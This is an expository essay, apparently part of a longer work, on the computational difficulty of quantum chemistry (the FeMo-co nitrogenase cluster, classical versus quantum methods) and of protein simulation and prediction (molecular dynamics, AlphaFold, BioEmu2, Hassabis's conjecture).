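Chemists usually need only the ground-state energy, the lowest energy the electrons can have for given positions of the nuclei, rather than the whole wave function. Comparing this energy before, during and after a reaction shows which products will form and how fast. The usual target is chemical accuracy, an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, an error of that size in the energy barrier changes the predicted speed of a reaction by a factor of about five. The total energy of the FeMo-co model is about −22,140 hartrees, the atomic unit of energy, and chemical accuracy is 0.0016 hartrees, so the calculation must be accurate to one part in 14 million.

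The simplest approximation, Hartree–Fock, uses a single arrangement of the electrons and adjusts the shapes of the orbitals until the energy is as low as possible. Each electron responds only to the average position of the others, whereas real electrons also avoid one another from moment to moment. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (Chan, 2024) gives a traditional rule of thumb that the error in the energy is about one electronvolt per pair of electrons, or 23 kcal/mol, which is far above chemical accuracy.

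Density functional theory (DFT) works with the electron density instead of the wave function. The density is a single number at each point in space, however many electrons there are, and in principle it is enough to determine the ground-state energy exactly. However, nobody knows a usable exact formula for one part of that energy, the exchange-correlation energy, so every practical DFT calculation approximates it. The best approximations typically give errors of a few kcal/mol for small molecules, and errors can be much larger for clusters of metal atoms.

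The GW method calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron. It accounts for how the other electrons rearrange and partly screen the added electron's charge, but it leaves out some of the finer interactions between them.

Coupled cluster theory starts from one arrangement of electrons in orbitals and adds corrections in which one, two, three or more electrons jump to other orbitals together. The method builds jumps by larger groups out of smaller ones. Calculating the corrections for single electrons and pairs, and estimating those for triples, gives energy differences close to chemical accuracy for most ordinary molecules. The method works poorly when no single arrangement is a good starting point.

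The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) needs no such starting point. It puts the orbitals in a row and limits how strongly the left and right parts can be entangled, meaning linked so that neither has a definite quantum state of its own. The bond dimension, *D*, sets this limit. For FeMo-co with *D* = 18,000, the method stores about 10¹¹ numbers instead of 10³⁵. Increasing *D* brings the answer closer to the exact one, but doubling *D* takes about eight times as much computation.

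| Method | What it leaves out | Growth with number of electrons *N* | Cost of ten times as many electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | Exact exchange and correlation | *N*³ | 1,000 times |
| GW | Some interactions with the added electron | *N*⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Coupled cluster, pairs | Independent jumps of three or more electrons | *N*⁶ | 1 million times |
| Coupled cluster, pairs and estimated triples | Part of the triples and all larger jumps | *N*⁷ | 10 million times |
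| Coupled cluster, up to four electrons | Independent jumps of five or more | *N*¹⁰ | 10 billion times |
| DMRG | Entanglement beyond the limit set by *D* | *N*³ to *N*⁴ if *D* stays fixed | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Exact, for the chosen orbitals | Nothing | Exponential | Out of reach |

### Band gaps as a worked example

Polynomial growth can also make a calculation impractically slow. The band gap of a crystal is the energy needed to lift an electron from the occupied states to the lowest free one. It determines the colour of an LED and is essential to how transistors work. The simplest DFT functional, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas. Suppose an LDA calculation takes one minute for a crystal with 100 outer electrons in its repeating unit. If we ignore constant factors and compare only *N*³ with *N*⁴, the running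 times are as follows.

| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The extra computation improves accuracy. LDA often gives band gaps that are too small by a factor of two or more. A GW calculation by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues in 2006 was off by 11% for zinc oxide, 8% for diamond and 7% for calcium oxide. In 2025, Max Großmann and colleagues found that this kind of GW overestimates measured gaps by about 15% on average, and that including some of the missing interactions removes the bias. The improved results were accurate enough to identify doubtful measurements. In some versions of GW, the amount of computation grows roughly as *N*³, so the exponent in the table is not a fundamental limit. Even a perfect calculation for a pure crystal does not give the exact band gap of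 a particular sample, because the gap also depends on the sample's temperature and impurities.

Machine learning has improved DFT itself. Skala, a functional that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, uses a neural network trained on accurate wave-function calculations. It reaches chemical accuracy for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, with about as much computation as simpler functionals. On broader tests it roughly matches the best functionals designed by hand. Those tests mostly cover compounds of the lighter, simpler elements, and training on such compounds includes little that resembles eight metal atoms with dozens of unpaired electrons.

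### How FeMo-co became a test for quantum computers

Garnet Chan, a chemist at Caltech, gave a talk on nitrogenase in 2011 at a Microsoft meeting on uses for quantum computers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required*. In 2017, Markus Reiher and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, used a model with 54 orbitals to estimate in detail the resources a quantum computer would need to calculate the ground-state energy of FeMo-co. They argued that such calculations could explain a reaction that ordinary computers had been unable to explain.

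Chan recalls in *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (Quantum Frontiers) that the 54-orbital model of the cluster turned out to be easy, and standard methods solved it in a few hours on a laptop. In the real cluster, each iron atom has four or five unpaired electrons, and it is hard to work out how they line up. The model's ground state had no unpaired electrons, and its wave function was simple, although one of that size can be impossible to store in the worst case.

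In 2019, Chan and colleagues published the 76-orbital model, which does have the unpaired electrons but was much harder to solve. Earlier DMRG calculations had an estimated error of about 63 kcal/mol, too large for reliable extrapolation to the exact answer.

### The 2026 estimate

In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) realised that the ground state was probably close to one fairly simple arrangement. Finding that arrangement was difficult because thousands of candidates have similar energies.

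They first treated the spin of each iron atom as an arrow pointing up or down. In the patterns they considered, four arrows point one way and three the other, and there are 35 ways to choose the three. Three of the seven irons carry one more electron than the rest, and for each spin pattern there are 18 ways to place these extra electrons on the atoms. Each one can occupy any of five orbitals on its atom, which gives 5³ = 125 possibilities. The total is 35 × 18 × 125 = 78,750 configurations.

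The true ground state blends related spin patterns, so fixing the arrows introduces an error. The error should be small, because the energy differences within such a blend are probably below 1 kcal/mol. Fixing the arrows also let the group give spin-up and spin-down electrons different orbitals, which made DMRG much more accurate for the same *D*.

The group then used cheap methods to eliminate most of the candidates:

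1. They ran Hartree–Fock from all 78,750 configurations and kept the best 24 for each spin pattern, 840 in total.
2. They recalculated those 840 using coupled cluster theory with pairs, and kept 12 to 24 per pattern.
3. They ranked the survivors using coupled cluster with triples, along with DMRG.
4. They applied their most expensive methods to three candidates, each with a different spin pattern.

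The best DMRG calculation still didn't reach the exact energy, giving a value about 8.8 kcal/mol above the final estimate. That value is a strict upper limit on the true energy, because the method can never give a lower one. The group fitted a curve to the results for smaller values of *D* and extended it to the exact limit, obtaining −22,140.4101 hartrees. Separately, they extrapolated coupled cluster results that included jumps of up to four electrons, and estimated the effect of larger jumps from a small cluster with two iron atoms. That gave −22,140.4111 hartrees, about 0.6 kcal/mol lower.

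This agreement is good evidence, since the two methods fail for different reasons, but it is not a guarantee, because no theory bounds the error of either extrapolation. The group's more cautious estimate has an error of ±1.25 kcal/mol, slightly above the threshold for chemical accuracy. The DMRG work took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. Reaching the same accuracy without extrapolation would take an estimated 4 billion core hours, or 23 hours of ideal use of the supercomputer Frontier.

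Other calculations show how such estimates can go wrong. Koh and colleagues checked published DMRG energies for a model of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. For a version with only 23 orbitals, the published energy was about 20 kcal/mol too high. Their own DMRG runs could settle at the same wrong value and still pass the usual test of convergence, but runs from a better starting state found the lower energy. The search through 78,750 configurations reduces this risk for FeMo-co but can't eliminate it.

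A good energy also does not guarantee a good wave function. *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026) used a neural network to represent the wave function of the same FeMo-co model. It reports that an ordinary version of the network reached lower energies than DMRG with *D* = 10,000 but described the spins unrealistically. A version with the correct total spin built in fixed this.

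### What the energy does not explain

The 2026 result is for one state of the enzyme, before the reaction begins, with the nuclei held still. Nobody can measure the total energy of the 76-orbital model in a laboratory, because the real cluster has more orbitals and sits inside a moving protein. Zhai and colleagues also studied models with up to 404 orbitals and included the average effect of the protein's motion. Mostly the same groups of spin patterns remained low in energy, but for these models they had to use methods that need less computation, which could not rank states less than about 5 kcal/mol apart. Several patterns may be present at room temperature.

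Chemists still do not know how the enzyme breaks the nitrogen bond. The leading proposal, developed by Roger Thorneley and David Lowe in the 1980s, has eight steps, each adding an electron and a proton. To test it, chemists need to know where the protons and nitrogen attach at each step, and how much energy it takes to get from one step to the next. The MIT chemist Daniel Suess told Quanta Magazine that researchers are "not even close" to a full description, although the new method is promising.

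Differences in energy are easier to calculate than totals, because errors in the parts of the molecule that do not change largely cancel. But a realistic calculation must include several hundred atoms, and in 2024 Chan considered DFT the only practical method at that size. The surrounding atoms also move, so chemists must average over many positions. In Chan's example, simulating a drug binding to a protein may require 100 nanoseconds of motion and about 100 million energy calculations. Finishing in a day would leave about a millisecond for each. Chemists therefore use simpler formulas for the forces, including the learned force models discussed in the next section.

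Understanding the mechanism would not necessarily improve fertiliser production. Chan estimates that nitrogenase uses about 24 gigajoules of chemical fuel per ton of ammonia, not counting the energy needed to build and maintain the enzyme. An efficient factory uses about 26 gigajoules per ton. The inventors of the industrial process found it by experiment in 1909, 17 years before Erwin Schrödinger published his equation.

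### Worst cases and ordinary molecules

Computer scientists have proved that finding ground-state energies is, in the worst case, among the hardest problems in a class called QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Such problems are called QMA-complete. If the answer to a problem in NP is yes, there is a short proof that an ordinary computer can check quickly. For a problem in QMA, the proof may be a quantum state, and a quantum computer checks it. Most researchers expect the hardest cases to take even a quantum computer exponential time.

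Alexei Kitaev found the first QMA-complete problem in 1999. He showed how to design interactions between particles so that their lowest-energy state records every step of a quantum computation and each mistake adds energy. Whether the lowest energy falls below a certain value then depends on whether some input makes the computation output yes. In 2022, Bryan O'Gorman, Sandy Irani, Bill Fefferman and James Whitfield proved that the ground-state problem for electrons in a fixed set of orbitals is also QMA-complete. Their construction encodes the hard problem in the shapes of the orbitals.

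An ordinary molecule has no orbitals chosen to encode a hard problem, so the proof does not show that nitrogenase is difficult to simulate. Chan points out that even finding the lowest possible Hartree–Fock energy is NP-hard, yet chemists use the method routinely. They start from the known orbitals of separate atoms, which usually leads quickly to a good answer. In the hardest cases, a real sample of a material may never reach its lowest-energy state either.

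Chan's alternative is what he calls the classical heuristic cost conjecture. It divides the work into finding a good starting state and refining it:

cost = number of starting states to try × cost of refining each one

He conjectures that the second factor grows only polynomially with the size of the molecule and the accuracy required. The first factor is often one, but it may grow exponentially when many states compete, as in FeMo-co. A quantum computer would have to do much the same search.

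The nitrogen molecule illustrates both factors. Coupled cluster theory describes it well at its normal bond length but poorly as the bond stretches. Starting from a different Hartree–Fock state helps much more than adding more corrections to the original one. At the longest bond Chan tested, the computation required rose roughly as the seventh power of the accuracy, so an answer ten times as accurate would take ten million times as much work. An exponential curve fitted slightly better. DMRG performed about equally well at all the bond lengths.

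In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for ordinary chemical problems that would be exponentially easier for a quantum computer, and found no convincing example. Such a problem needs a starting state that is easy to prepare but exponentially hard to refine on an ordinary computer. For chains of carbon and hydrogen, the computation needed for a suitable coupled cluster method grew only linearly with length, while the error per carbon atom stayed constant. For iron–sulphur clusters, simple starting states quickly worsened as the number of metal atoms increased. In FeMo-co, the best single arrangement they found made up about one ten-millionth of the ground state, so a quantum computer starting from it would need millions of attempts.

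The 2026 work changed that last result. Zhai and colleagues used different orbitals for the two spins and found a single arrangement whose overlap with their best DMRG state was 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. The insight that made the problem manageable on ordinary computers would therefore also help a quantum computer.

Whitfield objects that twenty years of work on one molecule tells us little about others. Chan replies that similar methods have worked for clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, and that no known enzyme cofactor has more transition metals than FeMo-co. That makes the conjecture plausible for enzymes of this kind. There is less evidence for materials, where the number of interacting atoms has no such limit. Chan says data are scarce for realistic systems whose electrons interact strongly.

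### What a quantum computer would add

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Two qubits can represent one orbital, one for each spin, so 152 error-free qubits can hold the whole state of the 76-orbital model. Measuring them gives only one arrangement of the electrons, not all 3.6 × 10³⁵ numbers that describe the state.

A procedure called phase estimation extracts the energy instead. A state with a definite energy changes only in its phase, which rotates like the hand of a clock at a speed proportional to the energy. The computer lets the state evolve and measures how far the phase has turned. Halving the error takes about twice as long. If the starting state is a mixture of states with different energies, the procedure returns one of those energies at random, and the probability of getting the ground state equals that state's share of the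 mixture.

Given a good starting state, a quantum computer can measure the energy with a known bound on the error, whereas the extrapolations have no such bound. But the machine is hard to build because real qubits make errors, and each reliable qubit therefore requires many physical ones.

Recent estimates differ mainly in the hardware they assume. In *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (2026), Low, Huggins and colleagues at Google pack reliable qubits more tightly on a conventional superconducting chip. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026), Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues at the company Alice & Bob use cat qubits, which strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) gives another estimate for a conventional design, and Koh and colleagues consider trapped ions.

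| Estimate | FeMo-co model | Physical qubits | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues, smallest machine | 54 orbitals | 89,000 | under a month |
| Low and colleagues, faster machine | 54 orbitals | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 orbitals | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 orbitals | 7,462 | 3.3 days |
| *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits* | 76 orbitals | 4.37 million | 8.7 hours |
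| Koh and colleagues | 76 orbitals | 15.7 million | 1.4 days |

No machine that meets any of these specifications exists yet. The lowest figures also depend on very good qubits. The estimate of 6,808 treats one kind of error as negligible, which in practice means a rate of about one in 10¹⁶. At one in 10¹¹, the estimate rises to about 12,000.

Koh and colleagues also compared prices, assuming that a large quantum computer would cost $7,000 an hour, the current price of reserving a machine with just 36 qubits. Ordinary computers were still cheaper for six of the seven systems they studied. For FeMo-co, the quantum computer would break even at a price between $721 and $12,114 an hour. The range is wide because their calculations stopped well short of chemical accuracy, so they had to extrapolate the cost of reaching it.

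### Following electrons through time

Whitfield expects quantum computers to show their main advantage in calculating how a system changes over time, and argues that they were never likely to show it on a single ground-state energy. Entanglement in ground states is usually limited, because electrons mostly affect their neighbours. After a disturbance such as a flash of light, it can spread and keep growing. DMRG must double *D* for each additional bit of entanglement, which makes the next step take about eight times as much computation. If entanglement grows steadily, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the length of time simulated. A quantum computer avoids this because its qubits can be entangled too.

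A quantum computer still has to work through the system's evolution. In 2007, Dominic Berry, Graeme Ahokas, Richard Cleve and Barry Sanders proved that no general method can simulate every quantum system for a time *t* in far fewer than *t* steps, when time is measured in units set by the system's largest energy. Researchers call this the no-fast-forwarding theorem.

The proof uses a particle that travels along two parallel tracks with *N* sections. A hidden bit for each section determines whether the tracks run straight or cross over. The interactions ensure that the particle reaches the far end after a time proportional to *N*. It arrives on its original track if the number of crossings is even, and on the other if it is odd. Even a quantum computer must look up at least *N*/2 of the hidden bits to learn whether that number is even or odd, so no simulation can predict which track the particle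 arrives on with far fewer lookups.

This result is stronger than any known for Rule 30, but it applies to general methods rather than to every system. A simulation can fast-forward electrons that do not interact with one another, much as it can skip steps in Rule 90. The theorem does not establish whether there is a shortcut for simulating the electrons in a particular molecule.

Without one, simulating a complete reaction would be far beyond even the quantum computers in the table. Measuring an energy to a thousandth of a hartree corresponds to following the electrons for a few tens of femtoseconds. Nitrogenase takes roughly a second to convert one nitrogen molecule, more than ten trillion times as long. If the energy measurement takes several hours, simulating the conversion would take billions of years at the same rate.

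Chemists can usually avoid tracking the electrons' motion. Electrons are so much lighter than nuclei that they normally settle into their ground state almost immediately as the nuclei move. The speed of a reaction then depends mainly on the energies of its intermediate states and the barriers between them, which chemists can calculate separately. This approach fails for some light-driven reactions, in which the electrons don't settle before the nuclei move.

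## Protein folding, simulated and predicted

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and many proteins reach it within milliseconds. A computer can find the folded shape by simulating the motion of every atom until the chain has folded, or by using a neural network to predict the final shape without simulating the folding. Prediction is far faster, but researchers can answer fewer questions with it.

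The main obstacle to simulating nitrogenase's metal cluster was the size of its quantum state. Most protein simulations avoid this problem by treating atoms as classical particles, each described by six numbers. The state of a protein and the surrounding water then fits easily in memory, and the main obstacle becomes the number of time steps.

### Half a trillion steps

Molecular dynamics moves every atom in steps of one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). The standard version, which *AMBERff at Scale* describes, treats atoms as balls and bonds as springs. A set of formulas called a force field gives the energy of any arrangement of the atoms. Besides the springs, it includes a fixed electric charge on each atom, a weak attraction between nearby atoms and a strong repulsion between atoms that touch. At each step, the computer calculates how the energy would change if each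 atom moved slightly, which gives the force on that atom. It then uses the forces to update the atoms' velocities, moves the atoms, and repeats.

The steps have to be this short because bonds vibrate quickly. A carbon-hydrogen bond vibrates once in about 11 femtoseconds, and a step must cover only a small part of that. Simulations with two-femtosecond steps usually hold these bonds at a fixed length. At room temperature a carbon atom travels at about 790 metres per second, so in two femtoseconds it moves roughly a hundredth of a bond's length.

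With time steps of 2 femtoseconds, simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes 10⁻³ ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps. At one step per second, the simulation would take about 16,000 years.

The first simulation of a protein, in 1977, covered 8.8 picoseconds (8.8 × 10⁻¹² seconds), according to *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023). The first microsecond simulation in explicit water came 21 years later, and several groups have reported runs of around a millisecond since 2010. The fastest machine for this work is Anton 3, which D. E. Shaw Research designed solely for molecular dynamics. It was still the newest Anton in *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2025). *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) gives its speed as 100 microseconds per day for a million atoms, using 512 nodes. At that speed, the machine computes about 580,000 two-femtosecond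 steps per second and takes ten days to simulate a millisecond.

A general-purpose chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, made by Cerebras, is even faster in one respect. *Breaking the mold* (2024) reports up to 1.144 million steps per second for 200,000 atoms. But the test used a simple model of forces designed for metals, and proteins in water need a more complicated one.

Adding processors helps more with simulating large systems than with simulating long times, because each time step has to finish before the next can start, as with the rows of Rule 110. The largest simulations of biological systems therefore cover very short times. The table uses figures that Poma, Cofas-Vargas and colleagues (2026) collected in *Computational methods in physical virology*.

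| System | Atoms | Simulated time | How many times longer a millisecond is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell of the hepatitis B virus | 6 million | 1 microsecond | 1,000 |
| Shell of HIV-1 | 64 million | 1.2 microseconds | 830 |
| Influenza A virus | 160 million | 0.121 microseconds | 8,300 |
| Coronavirus in an airborne droplet | over 1 billion | 0.002 microseconds | 500,000 |

Simulations that test only how many atoms a computer can handle have been much larger. In 2024 the supercomputer Frontier simulated 466 billion atoms of water, according to ORNL's *Breaking benchmarks*, enough to fill a cube about 1.7 micrometres on a side. *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy* (Suo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a materials simulation of 1.62 trillion atoms.

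### What even a perfect run leaves out

Even if a computer carried out all 5 × 10¹¹ steps without any rounding error, the simulation would still not be exact, because the forces are approximate. Researchers choose the stiffness of the springs and the charges on the atoms so that the force field matches experiments and quantum calculations on small molecules. The charges then stay the same, although real electrons shift as atoms move. In most force fields, bonds also cannot break, so the simulation cannot include chemical reactions.

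Force-field errors can be large. In *UBio-MolFM*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared a common force field with density functional theory (DFT) on 100 shapes of the drug cyclosporine A, a ring of 11 amino acids. The relative energies differed by roughly 10 kcal/mol, ten times the threshold for chemical accuracy. Software had assigned the force field's parameters, so parameters fitted by hand by experts might be more accurate.

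Molecular dynamics also treats the nuclei as classical particles, which is a poor description of hydrogen. A classical vibration at room temperature has an average energy of about 0.6 kcal/mol, whereas quantum mechanics gives a vibrating carbon–hydrogen bond at least 4.3 kcal/mol, even at absolute zero. Some newer models correct for this. *The Convergence Frontier* (2026) describes FeNNix-Bio1, which includes quantum effects of the nuclei and needs about as much computation as a classical simulation.

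### Why averages are more reliable than single runs

The motion of atoms in a liquid is chaotic, and two simulations can drift apart even when both start from the same file. A parallel computer may add up the forces on an atom in a different order each time, which can change the rounded total by about one part in 10¹⁶. If the difference doubles every picosecond, it becomes as large as the values themselves after about 53 picoseconds. A millisecond folding run is 19 million times longer. Nobody could therefore predict where a particular atom will be at the end. Nobody knows the starting velocities of the atoms in a real test tube either, so researchers draw them at random.

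Averages over a long simulation do not depend on the starting velocities. At a fixed temperature, a protein takes up each arrangement with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the arrangement, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Two long runs can therefore differ in every detail and still agree on how often the protein is folded. For example, Huang and colleagues estimated that cyclosporine A's compact form lies 3.5 kcal/mol above its open form in water, which means the molecule is compact only about 0.3% of the time.

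However, the timescale problem also affects averages, which will be wrong unless a run is long enough for the protein to take all its important shapes. Huang and colleagues also simulated a potassium channel, a protein that lets potassium ions through a cell membrane, five times from the same structure. In four runs, a column of ions stayed in contact for the whole nanosecond. In the fifth, the ions separated after 700 picoseconds. They could not tell whether this was a rare but real event or a fault in the model, and five one-nanosecond runs are too few to settle it.

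### How AlphaFold skipped the folding

In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein takes the shape with the lowest free energy, a quantity that combines energy with the number of ways the atoms can arrange themselves. A protein could not find this shape by trying every possibility. Hassabis's Nobel lecture *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024) put the number of possible shapes of a typical protein at about 10³⁰⁰. A protein that tried a new one every two femtoseconds would get through only 5 × 10¹¹ in a millisecond. Yet real proteins do fold in that time, a puzzle known as Levinthal's paradox. Their energy must therefore fall in a way that guides them towards the right shape.

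Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and compares it with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other, so the comparison gives clues about which parts are close together. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it has learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. It then produces coordinates for the atoms and feeds its answer back in several times to improve it. The intermediate answers are guesses at the final shape, not stages of the physical folding.

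AlphaFold 2's typical error was about the width of an atom in the 2020 round of CASP, a regular contest in predicting protein structures entrants have not seen. DeepMind has since used it to predict structures for about 200 million proteins. A prediction takes seconds, whereas a simulation on Anton 3 would take days.

AlphaFold can predict a protein's final shape without simulating the folding because that shape hardly depends on the path the protein takes to it, just as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. But AlphaFold does not model forces, temperature or time, so it cannot predict how fast a protein folds, which shapes it passes through or how often it misfolds. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, call its output a "static snapshot". AlphaFold therefore provides a shortcut to one property of the final state, and the motion of the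 atoms during folding could still be computationally irreducible.

The shortcut also depended on decades of laboratory work. Hassabis notes that a single structure could take years to determine. AlphaFold learned from the results of folding in nature, and it would have had no training data if biologists had known only the laws of physics.

### Learned forces

Other neural networks make simulation itself more accurate. According to *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), researchers calculate the energies and forces for millions of small groups of atoms, mainly with DFT. They train a network to reproduce the results, then use it in place of the force field. The steps are the same as before, but the forces are close to those from DFT.

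This takes far less computing than running DFT at every step. Even with recent improvements to the method, *Accelerating Locality-Driven Integration in Quantum Chemistry with Block-Structured Matrix Multiplication* (2026) reports only about 35 picoseconds of direct quantum simulation for a chain of 16 amino acids. The version without the improvements reached 0.088 picoseconds in the same running time.

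Kabylda, Brünig and colleagues (2026) trained the force models in *SO3LR Tauri* on 148 million structures that together contain 85 chemical elements. On one graphics processor (GPU), the models take 0.7 to 3.2 microseconds per atom per step. A protein in water with 100,000 atoms would need 0.07 to 0.32 seconds per step, so simulating a millisecond in steps of two femtoseconds would take 1,100 to 5,100 years. UBio-MolFM runs at 0.24 steps per second for the potassium channel, which has 108,964 atoms with its surroundings. At the same step length, a millisecond would take 66,000 years. Many GPUs together are faster, but *Quantum-accurate atomistic modeling of enzyme catalysis using a machine learned potential* (2026) reports only millions of steps a day on 32 of them. Even at ten million steps a day, a millisecond would take 137 years.

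The medium-sized Tauri model has an average error of 0.45 kcal/mol for the attraction between pairs of molecules, measured against highly accurate quantum methods. For drugs in the binding sites of proteins, the average error is 3.8 kcal/mol. That is only 2% of the total attraction, but if the whole error carried over into the strength of binding, the predicted binding constant would be off by a factor of about 600. Part of the error usually cancels when chemists compare two similar drugs. The errors in the forces are several times larger for some transition-metal compounds than for proteins, partly because Kabylda and colleagues trained the model on fewer such compounds.

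UBio-MolFM's energies for the 100 shapes of cyclosporine A differ from DFT by only 0.44 kcal/mol. Its simulated water molecules diffuse 18% more slowly than in experiments, though the water's density and structure are about right. The potassium channel results are harder to judge. The column of touching ions that appeared with the learned forces never formed in ten runs with standard force fields, so the choice of forces alone can decide what a simulation shows. The closest experiment, which used infrared light, suggests that water separates the ions. But the channel in that experiment held fewer ions than the simulated one, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict the simulation.

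Coarse-graining, which replaces groups of atoms with larger beads, can make up some of the lost time. *FlashSchNet* (2026) describes a learned force model of this kind. In simulations using the model, a small protein called villin reached its folded state several times. These simulations follow the folding, though in less detail, and the test covered only five proteins, all known to fold quickly.

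### Predicting many shapes at once

Proteins keep moving after they have folded. The enzyme adenylate kinase, for example, has two flaps that close over the molecules it works on. To understand such a protein, biologists need to know its ensemble, which is the set of shapes it takes and how much time it spends in each.

Several neural networks now generate ensembles directly. *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025) explains that they draw each shape independently, whereas successive frames of a simulation closely resemble one another. One of the most ambitious is Microsoft's BioEmu2 (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, *BioEmu2*, 2026). It was trained on known structures and a large collection of molecular dynamics runs, and it handles proteins together with DNA, RNA, drugs and ions.

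In tests against molecular dynamics, BioEmu2's estimates of how common each shape was were off by 0.7 to 1.2 kcal/mol. An error of 1 kcal/mol makes a shape look about five times too common or too rare. The 0.7 to 1.2 range covers only the shapes that BioEmu2 generated. For proteins and their complexes, it produced about half of the shapes that an equally large sample from a simulation would contain, and the missing ones may matter. It also tends to reproduce the errors of the Amber force fields used in the simulations it was trained on.

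BioEmu2 can also jump ahead in time. Given a structure and a delay, it randomly samples a structure that the molecule might have reached after that delay. One jump of five microseconds replaces 2.5 billion simulation steps of two femtoseconds each. This is a faster way to estimate the statistics of the motion, but it does not calculate the specific future that follows from the exact starting state.

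Gastegger and colleagues used such jumps to study PUMA, a protein with a floppy section that folds only when it attaches to another protein, MCL-1. They ran 500 trajectories from the same starting structure, each covering about 6.5 milliseconds. PUMA attached correctly in 78% of them, and about three quarters of these runs first passed through a state with a misplaced helix. Together, the runs cover more than three seconds. Anton 3 would need 89 years to simulate that much time at the speed quoted above for a million atoms, though it would be faster for a system this small. With 500 runs, the 78% has a sampling error of about two percentage points. The error from BioEmu2 itself could be much larger, and nobody has measured it.

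Motion is a weak point of these models. On 78 systems, BioEmu2's movements over 100 nanoseconds mostly matched molecular dynamics simulations, and those that didn't were usually too fast. Gastegger and colleagues do not consider its speeds established for slower processes, including folding and the release of drugs.

The strength of binding is also difficult to measure, because a strongly bound drug is so rarely loose. BioEmu2 correctly showed one such drug attached in every sample. But in a box ten nanometres wide, a drug with a dissociation constant of 4 nanomolar, which is typical of a strong binder, would be loose in only about one sample in 400,000. A drug that bound ten times more weakly would look the same in a thousand samples. To measure the difference, researchers have to push the model towards the rare loose states and then correct the statistics for the push. *All-Atom GPCR-Ligand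 Dynamics Simulation via a Residual Latent Flow Mode* (2026) found that models that include only the protein also miss changes of shape that the drug causes.

Predictions can be badly wrong for proteins unlike those in the training data. An error in the underlying structure prediction carries over to the ensemble, and *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) gives the immune protein pro-IL-18 as an example. For one complex of 4,020 amino acids, BioEmu2 placed the atoms an average of 71 ångströms from their true positions. Adding a single contact between two of the chains as input reduced the error to five ångströms. A wide spread of predicted shapes is also ambiguous, because it may mean either that the protein is flexible or that the prediction is uncertain.

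### Hassabis's conjecture

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis generalized from AlphaFold and conjectured that a classical learning algorithm, one that runs on an ordinary rather than a quantum computer, can efficiently discover and model any pattern "that can be generated or found in nature".

In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), Hassabis argued that natural things should have a structure that a neural network can learn and use to narrow down a search. They are not random, because they have survived some process of selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shaped proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and the orbits of planets are the ones that lasted. Where there is no such structure, as perhaps in factoring large numbers, he accepts that an ordinary computer may have to try every possibility.

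In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model of folding on a grid. Natural proteins seem to avoid the hard cases, probably because a protein that could not fold quickly would be of little use to a cell. Most random chains of amino acids do not settle into a single shape at all. Natural selection can therefore make a problem easy in practice even if it is intractable in the worst case.

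But natural selection favours what works, which is not always predictable. The protein PUMA has no fixed shape until it binds its partner, and viruses benefit from changing their surfaces in ways that an immune system is not prepared for. Even when a structure is a product of selection, there may be too few examples for a model to learn from. RNA evolved just as proteins did, yet 61% of BioEmu2's structures for single RNA strands had colliding atoms or distorted bonds before correction. Corrections based on known geometry reduced this to 4%.

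The conjecture is too vague to test as it stands, partly because the meaning of "efficiently" is unclear. Hassabis and Manyika point out that AlphaFold relies on a great deal of advance computing, which the usual measures of difficulty leave out. If that computing isn't counted, a big enough table of stored answers makes any finite set of questions easy. Hassabis also said in the interview that ordinary computers could probably model most cellular automata, because one can just run them forward. If running every step counts as efficient, Rule 30 supports the conjecture, but the conjecture no longer implies that a shortcut exists.

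Another problem is deciding what counts as a pattern in nature. People are part of nature, and they generate encrypted messages and large numbers that are hard to factor. Excluding these as man-made is reasonable if done beforehand. Otherwise any failure could be attributed to a lack of natural structure or to too little data.

A testable version of the claim might concern proteins from families absent from the training data. It would specify the property to be predicted, the acceptable error, and how fast the data and computing, including training, may grow with chain length. AlphaFold's success at CASP would support such a claim for the final shapes of many proteins. BioEmu2 gives weaker support for a claim about ensembles, since it misses about half of the shapes in its own tests.

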